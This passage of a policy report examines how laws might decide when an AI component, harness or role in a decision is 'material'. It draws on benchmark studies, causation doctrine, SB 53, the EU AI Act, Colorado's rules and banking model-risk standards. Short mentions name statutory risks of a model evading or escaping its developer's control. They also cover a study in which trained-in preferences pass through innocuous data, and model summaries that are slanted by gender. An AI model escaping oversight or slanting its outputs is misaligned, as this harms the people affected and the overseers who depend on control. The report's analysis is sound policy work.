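Other tests have also found that the harness can have a large effect on scores. In *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests models on analysing biological data, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 38.4 percent in a basic harness, 48.1 in Claude Code and 61.7 in a third harness, the Latch agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model lost 34 points or more when it moved from one harness to another. By contrast, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a coding test with one standard harness. The comparison is imperfect because these results come from different tests, but it suggests that among the best models, a change of harness can matter more than a change of model.

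*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In a statistical model fitted across many benchmarks and adjusted for the difficulty of each, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. The two results may not conflict. A range depends on its extremes, so including one weak model will make the choice of model look more important than it does in a comparison of six leading models.

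A cleaner way to separate the effects is to run every model in every harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five open-weight models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks such as finding a lab value in a long patient history or resolving an insurance denial. They ran each combination three times, 8,025 runs in all, and treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

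The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does with a particular harness than their separate effects predict. Each term's part of the total variation is the sum of its squared values. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the total. No harness was best everywhere, and harnesses usually differed more in how often the model produced any answer than in how good the answers were. That may be a problem for a rule about dangerous skills, because a harness that merely keeps a model going until it finishes could raise its score on almost any long task.

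The formula measures the harness only as a whole, but a rule about components might have to measure its parts. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five parts of a harness on and off in all 32 combinations around a small Llama model and calculated exact Shapley values. On questions that require looking things up, tool access contributed +0.177 on a scale from 0 to 1, and planning instructions contributed −0.029. The five values, some of them negative, add up to about 0.164. Tool access therefore accounts for 108 percent of the net total, or 70 percent if the minus signs are ignored, as Liu does. A law with a 25 percent threshold would have to specify which total it means, and whether a component that makes the system worse could be material.

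The exact calculation was feasible only because there were five parts. Each further part doubles the number of combinations, so ten parts need 1,024 tests and twenty need about a million. For larger systems, analysts estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which parts can be added. The extra testing can be worthwhile. *SkillShapley* (2026) ranked the steps in an agent's written instructions by several methods and then deleted the top-ranked ones. Across three tasks, deleting the steps ranked highest by Shapley value reduced performance faster than deleting those picked by any other method, including simple ablation.

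### Turning a contribution into training compute

Scores on different tests, such as code repair and chemistry, are hard to compare directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the factor by which a plain model's training compute would have to increase for it to match the improved model. If an improved model trained with C operations scores as well as a plain model trained with C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C. The fivefold and twentyfold figures that Pistillo and colleagues report match the 2023 paper's findings, and the fine-tuning behind them usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

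One estimate expresses a component's contribution as the increase in training compute that would raise the score by the same amount. Checking each step of a mathematical solution, not only the answer, raised a model's score by 8 points. A larger model trained with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher without this check. If scores rise by the same amount each time compute doubles, the 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

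This measure is attractive to legislators because a harness worth ten times the training compute could count as ten times the FLOP. But the result depends heavily on how much the test rewards extra training. If ten times the training compute would raise the base model's score on the bank's code test by 20 points, the 15 points gained from fine-tuning are worth 10^(15/20), or 5.6, times the compute. That takes the model from 4 × 10^25 FLOP to an equivalent of 2.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold. If ten times the compute would raise the score by 40 points, the same fine-tuning is worth only 2.4 times the compute, and the model stays just below the threshold at 9.5 × 10^25.

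Expressing a component's contribution as an equivalent increase in training compute gives very large figures where more training barely helps. Davidson and colleagues estimated that careful data cleaning, combined with submitting the model's most frequent answer, improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 million on one set of mathematics problems and by 6 on another. They called some of their estimates implausibly high. They gave no estimate for many harnesses, because a model without a harness can't do the task at any size.

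Their paper surveyed models that are now several generations old, and later work has revisited the method with controlled experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements to training itself, not to finished models. The gains measured separately multiply to 21.7-fold over an older type of network called an LSTM, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. As Davidson and colleagues had suspected, separate gains don't simply multiply, so a regulator can't multiply separate estimates for a product's parts. For the bank's assistant, the combined gain is larger than the product. At 20 points for every tenfold increase, fine-tuning is equivalent to a 5.6-fold increase and the harness to a 10-fold increase, which multiply to 56-fold, but the 50 points they add together are equivalent to 316-fold.

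Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gain varies with the standard of performance. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers, the design behind current language models, was worth 7.9 times the compute at a low standard and 29 times at a higher one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concluded, partly from experiments with two small models, that methods which need a lot of compute to work tend to bring larger gains. The gain also depends on the baseline. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a sequence of ever larger models using one recent design improves by about 63 percent a year measured against LSTMs, but has only a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. A statute that counted compute-equivalent FLOP would need to name the reference model, and that choice could decide who was covered.

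All these experiments were small, and none tested harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved capability about as much as using ten times the compute in the main training run. This is the closest thing to a current figure for gains after that run, but reasoning models also use much more compute at inference.

### Abilities that arrive through data

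Measuring what a data set contributes is harder than measuring what a harness contributes, because nobody can switch the data off once a model has learned from it. Distillation shows that the contribution can be large. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model trained further on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This extra training took about 2.5 percent of the compute used to train Orca originally, and the model then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. They estimate that the gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute, but the estimate is loose because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute.

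A strong model can also improve a weaker one without any training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small OpenAI model improved somewhat with a harness it had built for itself and much more with harnesses that stronger models had built. The study could not establish which techniques caused the gains, because they usually appeared together. The stronger model is not part of the finished system in either case, so ablation can test the answers or the harness it produced, but not the model itself.

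The direct way to measure a data set's contribution is to retrain the model without it. If the software firm had bought equal amounts of data from three suppliers, calculating exact Shapley values would take six more training runs, one on each supplier's data alone and one on each pair. At the chip prices assumed earlier, these runs would cost about $33 million, three times as much as the fine-tuning. Influence functions, a cheaper approximation, estimate how a model's output would change if a given passage had carried slightly more weight in training. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many passages.

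Reading a data set is not enough to measure its contribution to a model. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the same base model on the lists. The copy also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models started from different base models, so a data set's contribution may depend on the model trained on it in ways that inspecting the data would not reveal. A rule requiring suppliers to document their sources would still work, but a rule making them liable for a measured share of the result would, for now, rest on estimates that no one can easily check.

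### What the law means by contribution

Courts have long had to decide whether one thing contributed to another, and they use more than one test. The strictest in common use is the "but-for" test, under which a cause counts if the harm would not have happened without it. Like ablation, this test can miss a cause when another would have produced the same result. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause. American courts developed the "substantial factor" test partly for such cases. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial.

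English law has a related idea, "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill from breathing dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of it. He could not prove that he would have stayed well without that part. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway, because that part had made a more than negligible contribution to the disease.

To apply the tests to the harness, suppose the scores came from a test of breaking into software, and an attacker has used the assistant to break into a company. The complete assistant succeeds against 70 targets in 100, and the assistant without its harness succeeds against 35. If those 35 are among the 70, half of the successful break-ins would have happened without the harness, so the chance that it made the difference in this one is 50 percent. Civil courts require more than 50 percent, so the harness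 falls just short. (Some American courts have used the same arithmetic in drug cases, requiring studies that show the drug more than doubled the risk.) The fine-tuning falls further short, at 30 in 70, or 43 percent. But the software firm supplied both, and the base model alone succeeds against only 20 targets. Together, the harness and fine-tuning made the difference in 50 of 70 cases, or 71 percent. Judging each component separately would therefore clear a firm that is more likely than not responsible.

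The harness very probably passes the substantial-factor test, since it doubled the success rate. In California, however, the jury instruction can add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the jury would have to consider the 50 percent again. Under the material-contribution test, the harness and the fine-tuning both easily count, but a data set that only made the assistant's messages more polite would not.

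California's SB 53 uses the looser term "contribute". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to mass casualties or losses above $1 billion in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The statute does not define "materially", but the choice of "contribute" probably still matters. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin with several other drugs, and a federal statute increased the dealer's sentence if the death "results from" the drug. The U.S. Supreme Court read "results from" as requiring but-for cause, and remarked that Congress could have written "contributes to"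 instead.

SB 53 indirectly addresses harnesses by excluding harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. If the bank's base model had been large enough for the law to cover, its developer could hardly ever use ablation to blame the harness, because the score without the model is 0. The developer would do better to argue that the attacker could have used a different model. If a rival open-weight model scored 66 in the same harness, the developer's model added only 4 of the 70 points. By that measure, no developer contributes much as long as a competitor has a similar model.

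Another exclusion suggests an answer. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The comparison is therefore with a library or a web search, and a developer can't excuse itself by pointing to another general model. The legislature did not extend that principle to harm caused together with other software, but it would be odd if the availability of a rival model excused a model's part in a cyberattack but not its instructions for making a weapon.

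Federal judges may have to answer this question under the AEGIS Act, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in SB 53, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft takes language from California's AI laws, and that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge in Washington for the order. If "materially contribute" carries over, that judge would have to decide, before any harm occurred and probably in a hurry, how much of the danger lies in the model and how much in the software around it. The text may well change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand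 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply to critics from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the aim as blocking models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. A test based on that description would not require a theory of contribution.

### Fixing the test and the comparison

The main objection to any contribution test is that a component has no fixed contribution to measure. Liu found that adding a step in which the model reviews its own work lowered a small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger one's by the same amount. The step made almost no difference on one of Liu's tasks and helped a good deal on the other, while instructions to plan ahead hurt on both. The result can also depend on which other models are included in the comparison. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and measured how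 well each model suited each harness, relative to the average. Leaving one unrelated model out of the calculation reduced the apparent fit between another model and its harness from 4.62 points to 1.92, although neither had changed.

A regulator can answer part of this question by fixing the test conditions. It could publish a set of tasks and a comparison system, such as a named open-weight model with a plain harness, and define a component's contribution as the difference it makes there. Two laboratories should then get the same result, apart from statistical error. ARC Prize similarly keeps its Standard harness the same for every provider so that scores are comparable. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) adds that a useful evaluation also states what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. If resource use is left out, a harness could look well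 designed when it had only used more inference.

Testing a component in a regulator's reference system can give repeatable results that don't reflect its effect in the firm's product. A bank's harness might add 5 points to the regulator's reference model but 35 to the bank's own assistant, and the second figure is the one that matters to the bank's customers. Components should therefore be tested in the product as the firm sells it, with the reference system supplying only the replacement for the part that testers take out. A component is then covered if replacing it with a standard equivalent lowers the product's score by more than a quarter. If the bank's assistant scores 70 with its own harness and 50 with the standard one, the drop is 29 percent and the harness is covered. If it scores 60 with the standard one, the drop is 14 percent and the harness is not covered.

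This would also settle the case of the two identical tools, provided testers replaced both at once. It would need a sensible rule for what counts as one component, or the harness maker could go back to selling two packages. The standard part would also have to be kept up to date. OpenAI complained that the reference harness for ARC-AGI-3 had fallen behind the way companies run their models and so understated what the models could do. A reference that is too weak makes every commercial harness look important. If a regulator updates the reference regularly, unchanged components will drop out of the rules as better free software appears. That is defensible if the aim is to control what a supplier adds to the danger that freely available systems already pose, which was also the reasoning behind the 2025 American exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones. It is much less defensible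 if the aim is to make sure that somebody has checked the assistant before the bank connects it to its files.

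## When does a model's role in a decision make it material?

A regulator could measure exactly what the harness adds to the bank's assistant and still not know whether anyone depends on the result. Many laws therefore attach duties to a system according to what people rely on it for, regardless of how a developer built it. Under such a rule, a simple formula that decides who gets a mortgage is subject to stricter duties than a leading model that writes birthday cards.

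Suppose an AI assistant condenses each loan application into one page, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan after reading only that page. The officer has full authority over the decision, and the assistant recommends nothing. But if the summary leaves out an applicant's second income, the officer won't know about it. European and American rules use different words for the degree of influence that matters, and they lead to different results in this case.

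### High-risk uses in the European Union

One of the AI Act's two high-risk groups, described earlier, covers AI in products that need outside safety certification, such as medical devices, lifts and machinery. AI falls in this group if it is the product itself or a "safety component" of it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A part can therefore qualify without having a safety purpose. For example, a model that sets a lift's speed to save electricity is a safety component if a wrong speed could injure passengers.

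The other group is a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under essential services, it includes systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. Natural persons are human beings, so the list may cover summaries of applications from households but not from companies. The infrastructure entry is the closest to the assistant's code repairs, but it covers only safety components used to run services such as water, electricity and road traffic, and the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

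Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Commission calls this a "filter mechanism", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A system can pass the filter by meeting any one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example from the Act's preamble |
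|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task. | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. | Polishing the language of a finished text |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from an earlier pattern |
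| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment. | Indexing, searching or translating files |

The preamble justifies exempting preparatory tasks because their output will have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The loan summary looks like a preparatory task, but no further assessment of the evidence follows it at the bank, because the officer sees only the summary. The software firm could answer that the condition describes the system's task and not the officer's habits, which the firm doesn't control. Both readings are plausible, but the firm's reading would exempt a system that shapes every decision.

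The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. A page that lists the applicant's income, debts and employer probably isn't profiling. If the assistant adds that the applicant "appears financially stretched", it has evaluated their economic situation, and the system is high-risk whatever the officer does afterwards.

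The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar division of labour in 2023. A German credit bureau, SCHUFA, supplied scores to lenders and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The AI Act is a different law, but the reasoning fits an officer who reads only the summary.

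A provider that relies on Article 6(3) makes the first assessment itself. It must document that assessment and register the system in a public database, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The guide warns firms to reassess any system they have already ruled out as high-risk because it only ranks, filters or prepares material for a human decision.

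The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, offer interpretation and practical examples. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) says the final version is targeted for the end of 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

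### Colorado's move from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's broad 2024 law on high-risk AI covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a loan or a job, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. The phrase resembles the courts' test of causation, but the statute defined it as an AI output that assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The law never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026.

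The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. This is harder to prove than the 2024 test, which required only that an output could change the outcome, because nobody knows what the officer would have decided without the output.

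Two exclusions may cover the loan summaries. A tool that a person uses solely to summarise or present information for human review is not automated decision-making technology, although the clause ends with "of administrative processing", which may confine it to clerical work. A decision also falls outside the law if the technology only summarises information and produces no score, recommendation, prediction or other inference that materially influences the result. Neither exclusion depends on whether the officer reads anything else. A plain summary is therefore probably excluded, but a summary that rates the applicant a "moderate risk" is not.

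To deal with the problem of proof, the state's lawyers proposed a presumption in the October 2026 draft of the rules. An inference about a person counts as a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agrees with it (Mondaq, *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026). The bank could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the officer independently analysed substantial primary evidence, but an officer who read only the summary could not show that. The standard is demanding even for careful firms. In an example from the draft, a tool that scores candidates for promotion is presumed to influence the decision even if the manager interviews every candidate and reads their files (National Law Review, *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, 2026).

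The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objects that a correlation between output and decision does not establish causation. For example, if a tool and an officer each independently refuse 30 percent of applicants, they will agree in 58 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A presumption based on agreement would then cover more than half of the decisions, even though the tool changed none. A real tool and a real officer would agree even more often because they would be assessing the same applicants.

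The objection is weaker if the presumption only starts an inquiry, because the bank holds the records and can answer it. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes an earlier version under which a firm could rebut the presumption by proving that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Software can do that easily by hiding the rating until the officer enters a provisional decision. This doesn't work for a plain summary, because the officer has nothing else to base a provisional decision on. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that speakers at the October hearing still disagreed about cases in which the tool and an independent human reach the same result.

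The state adopted its rules on 19 November, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. If the bank's tool is covered, the bank must tell applicants that it uses the tool, explain a refusal within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The notices that federal credit law already requires can meet some of these requirements if they also satisfy the state's rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the law, and the state can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

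Colorado's test also covers some makers of components. A firm counts as a developer if it makes a component that it designed, marketed or contracted for use in covered technology, but not if someone builds the component in without the firm's actual knowledge. If the assistant rated applicants, the supplier that sold past loan applications for use in a lending tool might be a developer, provided a data set counts as a component. The company that published the base model would not be, because it has never heard of the software firm. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August proposal, gave the example of a firm much like the software firm, which would have had to obtain the component makers' documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on to its customers.

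### California's rules and the federal "principal basis" test

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions begin to apply on the same day as Colorado's law. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing and employment. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, cited this wording when it asked Colorado to raise its threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different".

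For the loan officer, however, California's test may be stricter. Under the state's regulations, technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An officer who never opens the application has not analysed the other relevant information, so on that reading California would cover a summary that Colorado excludes. But California's privacy law exempts most of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy law, so the difference matters more for employers and landlords who use summaries in the same way.

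Federal agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It classes an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must then test the system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind private banks. If a federal loan programme used the assistant as the bank does, the summary would be a principal basis for its decisions, because the officers would have no other basis for them.

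The table applies each wording to three versions of the bank's practice. It leaves out the Californian exemption for financial data and treats the bank as if the federal test applied to it.

| Rule | Plain summary, officer reads nothing else | Summary with a risk rating, officer reads nothing else | Summary with a risk rating, officer also studies the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 6(3) | Disputed | High-risk | High-risk |
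| Colorado, "materially influence" | Probably outside | Covered | Presumed covered if the decision agrees with the rating |
| California, "substantially replace" | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Federal agencies, "principal basis" | High-impact | High-impact | Depends on the weight of the rating |

In Europe and Colorado, the assistant's legal status depends mostly on what the software produces. The software firm can assess that before selling the assistant, but a plain summary may escape oversight. In California and under the federal test, the status depends more on what the officer does, which is closer to the law's purpose. But the software firm can't see how the officer uses the assistant, and that use may change. An officer who studies every file in January may read only summaries by June, which could change the assistant's legal status even though nobody had altered the software.

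The New York rule mentioned earlier uses a test of this kind. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only of tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which, because employers that considered themselves exempt did not have to say so. Europe avoids this problem by listing exempt systems in a public database.

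### How far people follow a system's output

These tests assume that human review makes a difference, but research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, gives reason to doubt it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events, while those whose aid failed to alert them to the same events caught 59 percent. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The students were not trained pilots and had little at stake.

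Officials handling real cases can be just as deferential. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Polish rights group Panoptykon. The clerks may have agreed with the software, but it is hard to believe that they looked closely and still agreed more than 99 times out of 100.

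In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that the change had only a small effect on release rates, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Experienced people who see the evidence themselves and hold firm views may give a score little weight. A legal test that presumed that a score always influences the decision would have been wrong about many of these judges.

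The bank's officers are less able to correct the model than a judge who can overrule a score, because they may not know what a summary has left out. Summaries can also be slanted without containing any recommendation. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real care records of 617 people from a London council, swapped the gender in each and asked language models to summarise both versions. He reported in 2025 that Google's Gemma model described men's health needs in more serious language than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. He did not test whether care workers then made different decisions, but a law that exempts summaries because they contain no score would not cover this possible influence.

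A bank could measure the influence itself. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applications to officers who read only the summary and another 1,000 to officers who read the whole file. The first group approves 620 and the second 680. The gap of 60 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the summaries changed the outcome for about 6 applicants in every 100, or more if some changes cancelled each other out. This would also address the Chamber of Commerce's objection about correlation, because random assignment isolates the cause. The test would take some officers' time, and the bank would have to repeat it when the model or the officers' habits changed.

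### How bank supervisors grade models

Bank supervisors have judged models by their role for much longer than AI legislators have. Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud. Under SR 11-7, American guidance from 2011, banks were expected to put more effort into checking models that were more complex, more widely used or had a larger potential impact, and to review every model at least once a year. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority later defined materiality more fully in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which combines size, such as the value of the loans or the number of customers a model affects, with the model's purpose and its importance to business decisions. A model used for every household loan would rate highly on both size and importance.

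On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes the new approach as "materiality-based". Banks can now do less routine work. According to Domino's *SR 26-2*, a software vendor's summary, the depth of a bank's checks should follow each model's risk instead of a fixed annual cycle, and fewer tools count as models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC, which insures deposits, had previously set its own threshold at $1 billion, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

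The guidance also contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism, according to the FDIC statement quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG's *Model risk management* adds that supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Without prescriptive requirements, a bank has no official figure above which a model is material and must set that threshold itself.

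The bank's assistant falls outside the guidance whatever its role, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the explanation that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." Agentic models carry out tasks by taking actions, as the assistant does when it repairs code. Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell note that generative models are still subject to the agencies' general risk management expectations, and the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

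Excluding generative models is odd for a system that grades models by role. If the bank replaced an old statistical scorecard with a generative model that rated the same applicants, the role would be unchanged, but the specific guidance would no longer apply. Banks are therefore left without specific guidance on the models they understand least. The agencies' caution is still understandable, because methods for checking a scorecard don't transfer easily to a model that writes text.

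### A percentage that supervisors can calculate

European rules define materiality numerically for some bank models. Large banks may use their own models to rate borrowers, and the ratings determine how much each loan counts towards the bank's "risk-weighted exposure". The bank must hold capital of at least 8 percent of that total. A new model that rates borrowers as safer lets the bank hold less capital, which gives the bank a reason to prefer such models.

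The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) set out when an EU bank needs its supervisor's permission to change a model. The Authority finished the text in March 2026, and the European Commission still has to endorse it. The standards use three percentages to sort changes by their effect on risk-weighted exposure for credit.

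| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole group's exposure by at least 1.5%, or the exposure of the loans that the model covers by at least 15% | Get permission first |
| Cuts the exposure of the loans that the model covers by at least 5% | Notify the supervisor two months before |
| Has a smaller effect | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

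Both ratios use the same numerator:

group effect = fall in the exposure of the loans the model covers ÷ group's total exposure before the change

model effect = fall in the exposure of the loans the model covers ÷ exposure of those loans before the change

Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposure, of which €24 billion comes from mortgages rated by one model. A revised model lowers the mortgage figure by €2.4 billion, which is 1.2 percent of the group's total and 10 percent of the exposure the model covers. The bank doesn't need permission for a change of this size, but it must give two months' notice. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, the change frees €192 million.

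Suppose the bank makes another change of the same kind, which cuts the mortgage figure by a further €0.9 billion. Alone, this is less than 0.5 percent of the group's exposure and about 4 percent of the mortgages'. Together, the two changes come to €3.3 billion, or 1.65 percent of the group's exposure, so the bank needs permission. The EBA's draft treats changes of the same nature as one, so the bank can't avoid the threshold by splitting them. It makes an exception for a change phased in over more than a year under a plan that the supervisor has received. If the bank is in doubt about a change's category, it must choose the stricter one. The Commission's guidelines on modified AI models leave open whether changes of the same nature count together.

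For changes to a model, only reductions count, because the supervisor worries that the bank will hold too little capital. Extending a model to new kinds of loan carries a different risk, which is that the model may not work on them. The bank therefore also needs permission for an extension if the added loans bring risk-weighted exposure equal to 15 percent or more of what the model covered before. If the mortgage model took on holiday homes with €4 billion of risk-weighted exposure, that would be about 17 percent of the €24 billion it covered before.

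A percentage works here because the bank can calculate the effect of a change. It runs the old and new models on the same loans for the same date and measures the difference in euros. The model has one job, the rules define the output, and the supervisor knows which direction of error is dangerous. None of this is true of the assistant's general abilities. The tests of contribution described earlier gave different results depending on the task, the baseline and the order of the parts, while the EBA fixes all three in advance.

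Even so, the EBA kept a list of fundamental changes that always need permission, whatever their effect on capital. It estimated that relying on percentages alone would have cut the number of material changes by about 70 percent, which it considered unwarranted. The list includes a switch from a simple linear model to a neural network, because a complex model is harder to explain and challenge, and some effects of such a change appear only at a different stage of the business cycle. The EBA also rejected lower percentages, which would have caught mostly harmless changes. It had already seen too many approvals leave supervisors short of time and banks waiting to install improvements to their models.

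The bank's assistant does not calculate capital, but these standards could still cover it. If officers relied on its summaries when grading borrowers, the bank might be changing the scope of information it uses to assign grades, and the draft requires two months' notice for such a change. The standards would then cover the assistant because of this one narrow use, although the American guidance excludes it because of the technology it is built on.

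### Influence spread over many decisions, and abilities without a use

Role tests apply to one decision-maker at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up across many. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 20 percent of a group of good applicants. If their errors are independent, an applicant who tries all three has a 0.8 percent chance of being refused by every one (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use summaries from the same base model and it slants them in the same way, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. None of the banks would find anything unusual in its own records. A supervisor could find the pattern only by comparing banks, and would need to know which model each one used.

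The larger gap concerns abilities that nobody has assigned to a decision. The developer of the base model gave it no particular job, so under most of these rules it has no role until someone else gives it one. Colorado generally excludes general chatbots that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, provided the terms of use forbid such use. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for loans, because if an officer pastes an application into such a chatbot and follows its advice, the bank chose to rely on it and can answer for the decision.

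A test based on a model's role in a decision is much less useful for the assistant's skill with code. The bank uses that skill to repair faults, which none of these rules treats as a consequential decision, and Colorado excludes cybersecurity work outright. Someone who stole the assistant could use the same skill to break into other companies' software, and would not file notices about its role.

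## Can a tested capability be the trigger?

Tests based on a system's role don't cover the assistant's skill with code, so a regulator could test that skill directly and attach duties to any model or system that reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. This test is closer than the others to what legislators fear, but it is hard to do well because the result depends on which tasks the testers choose, how hard they try to draw out the model's skill and how many attempts they allow.

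### From a harm to a decision

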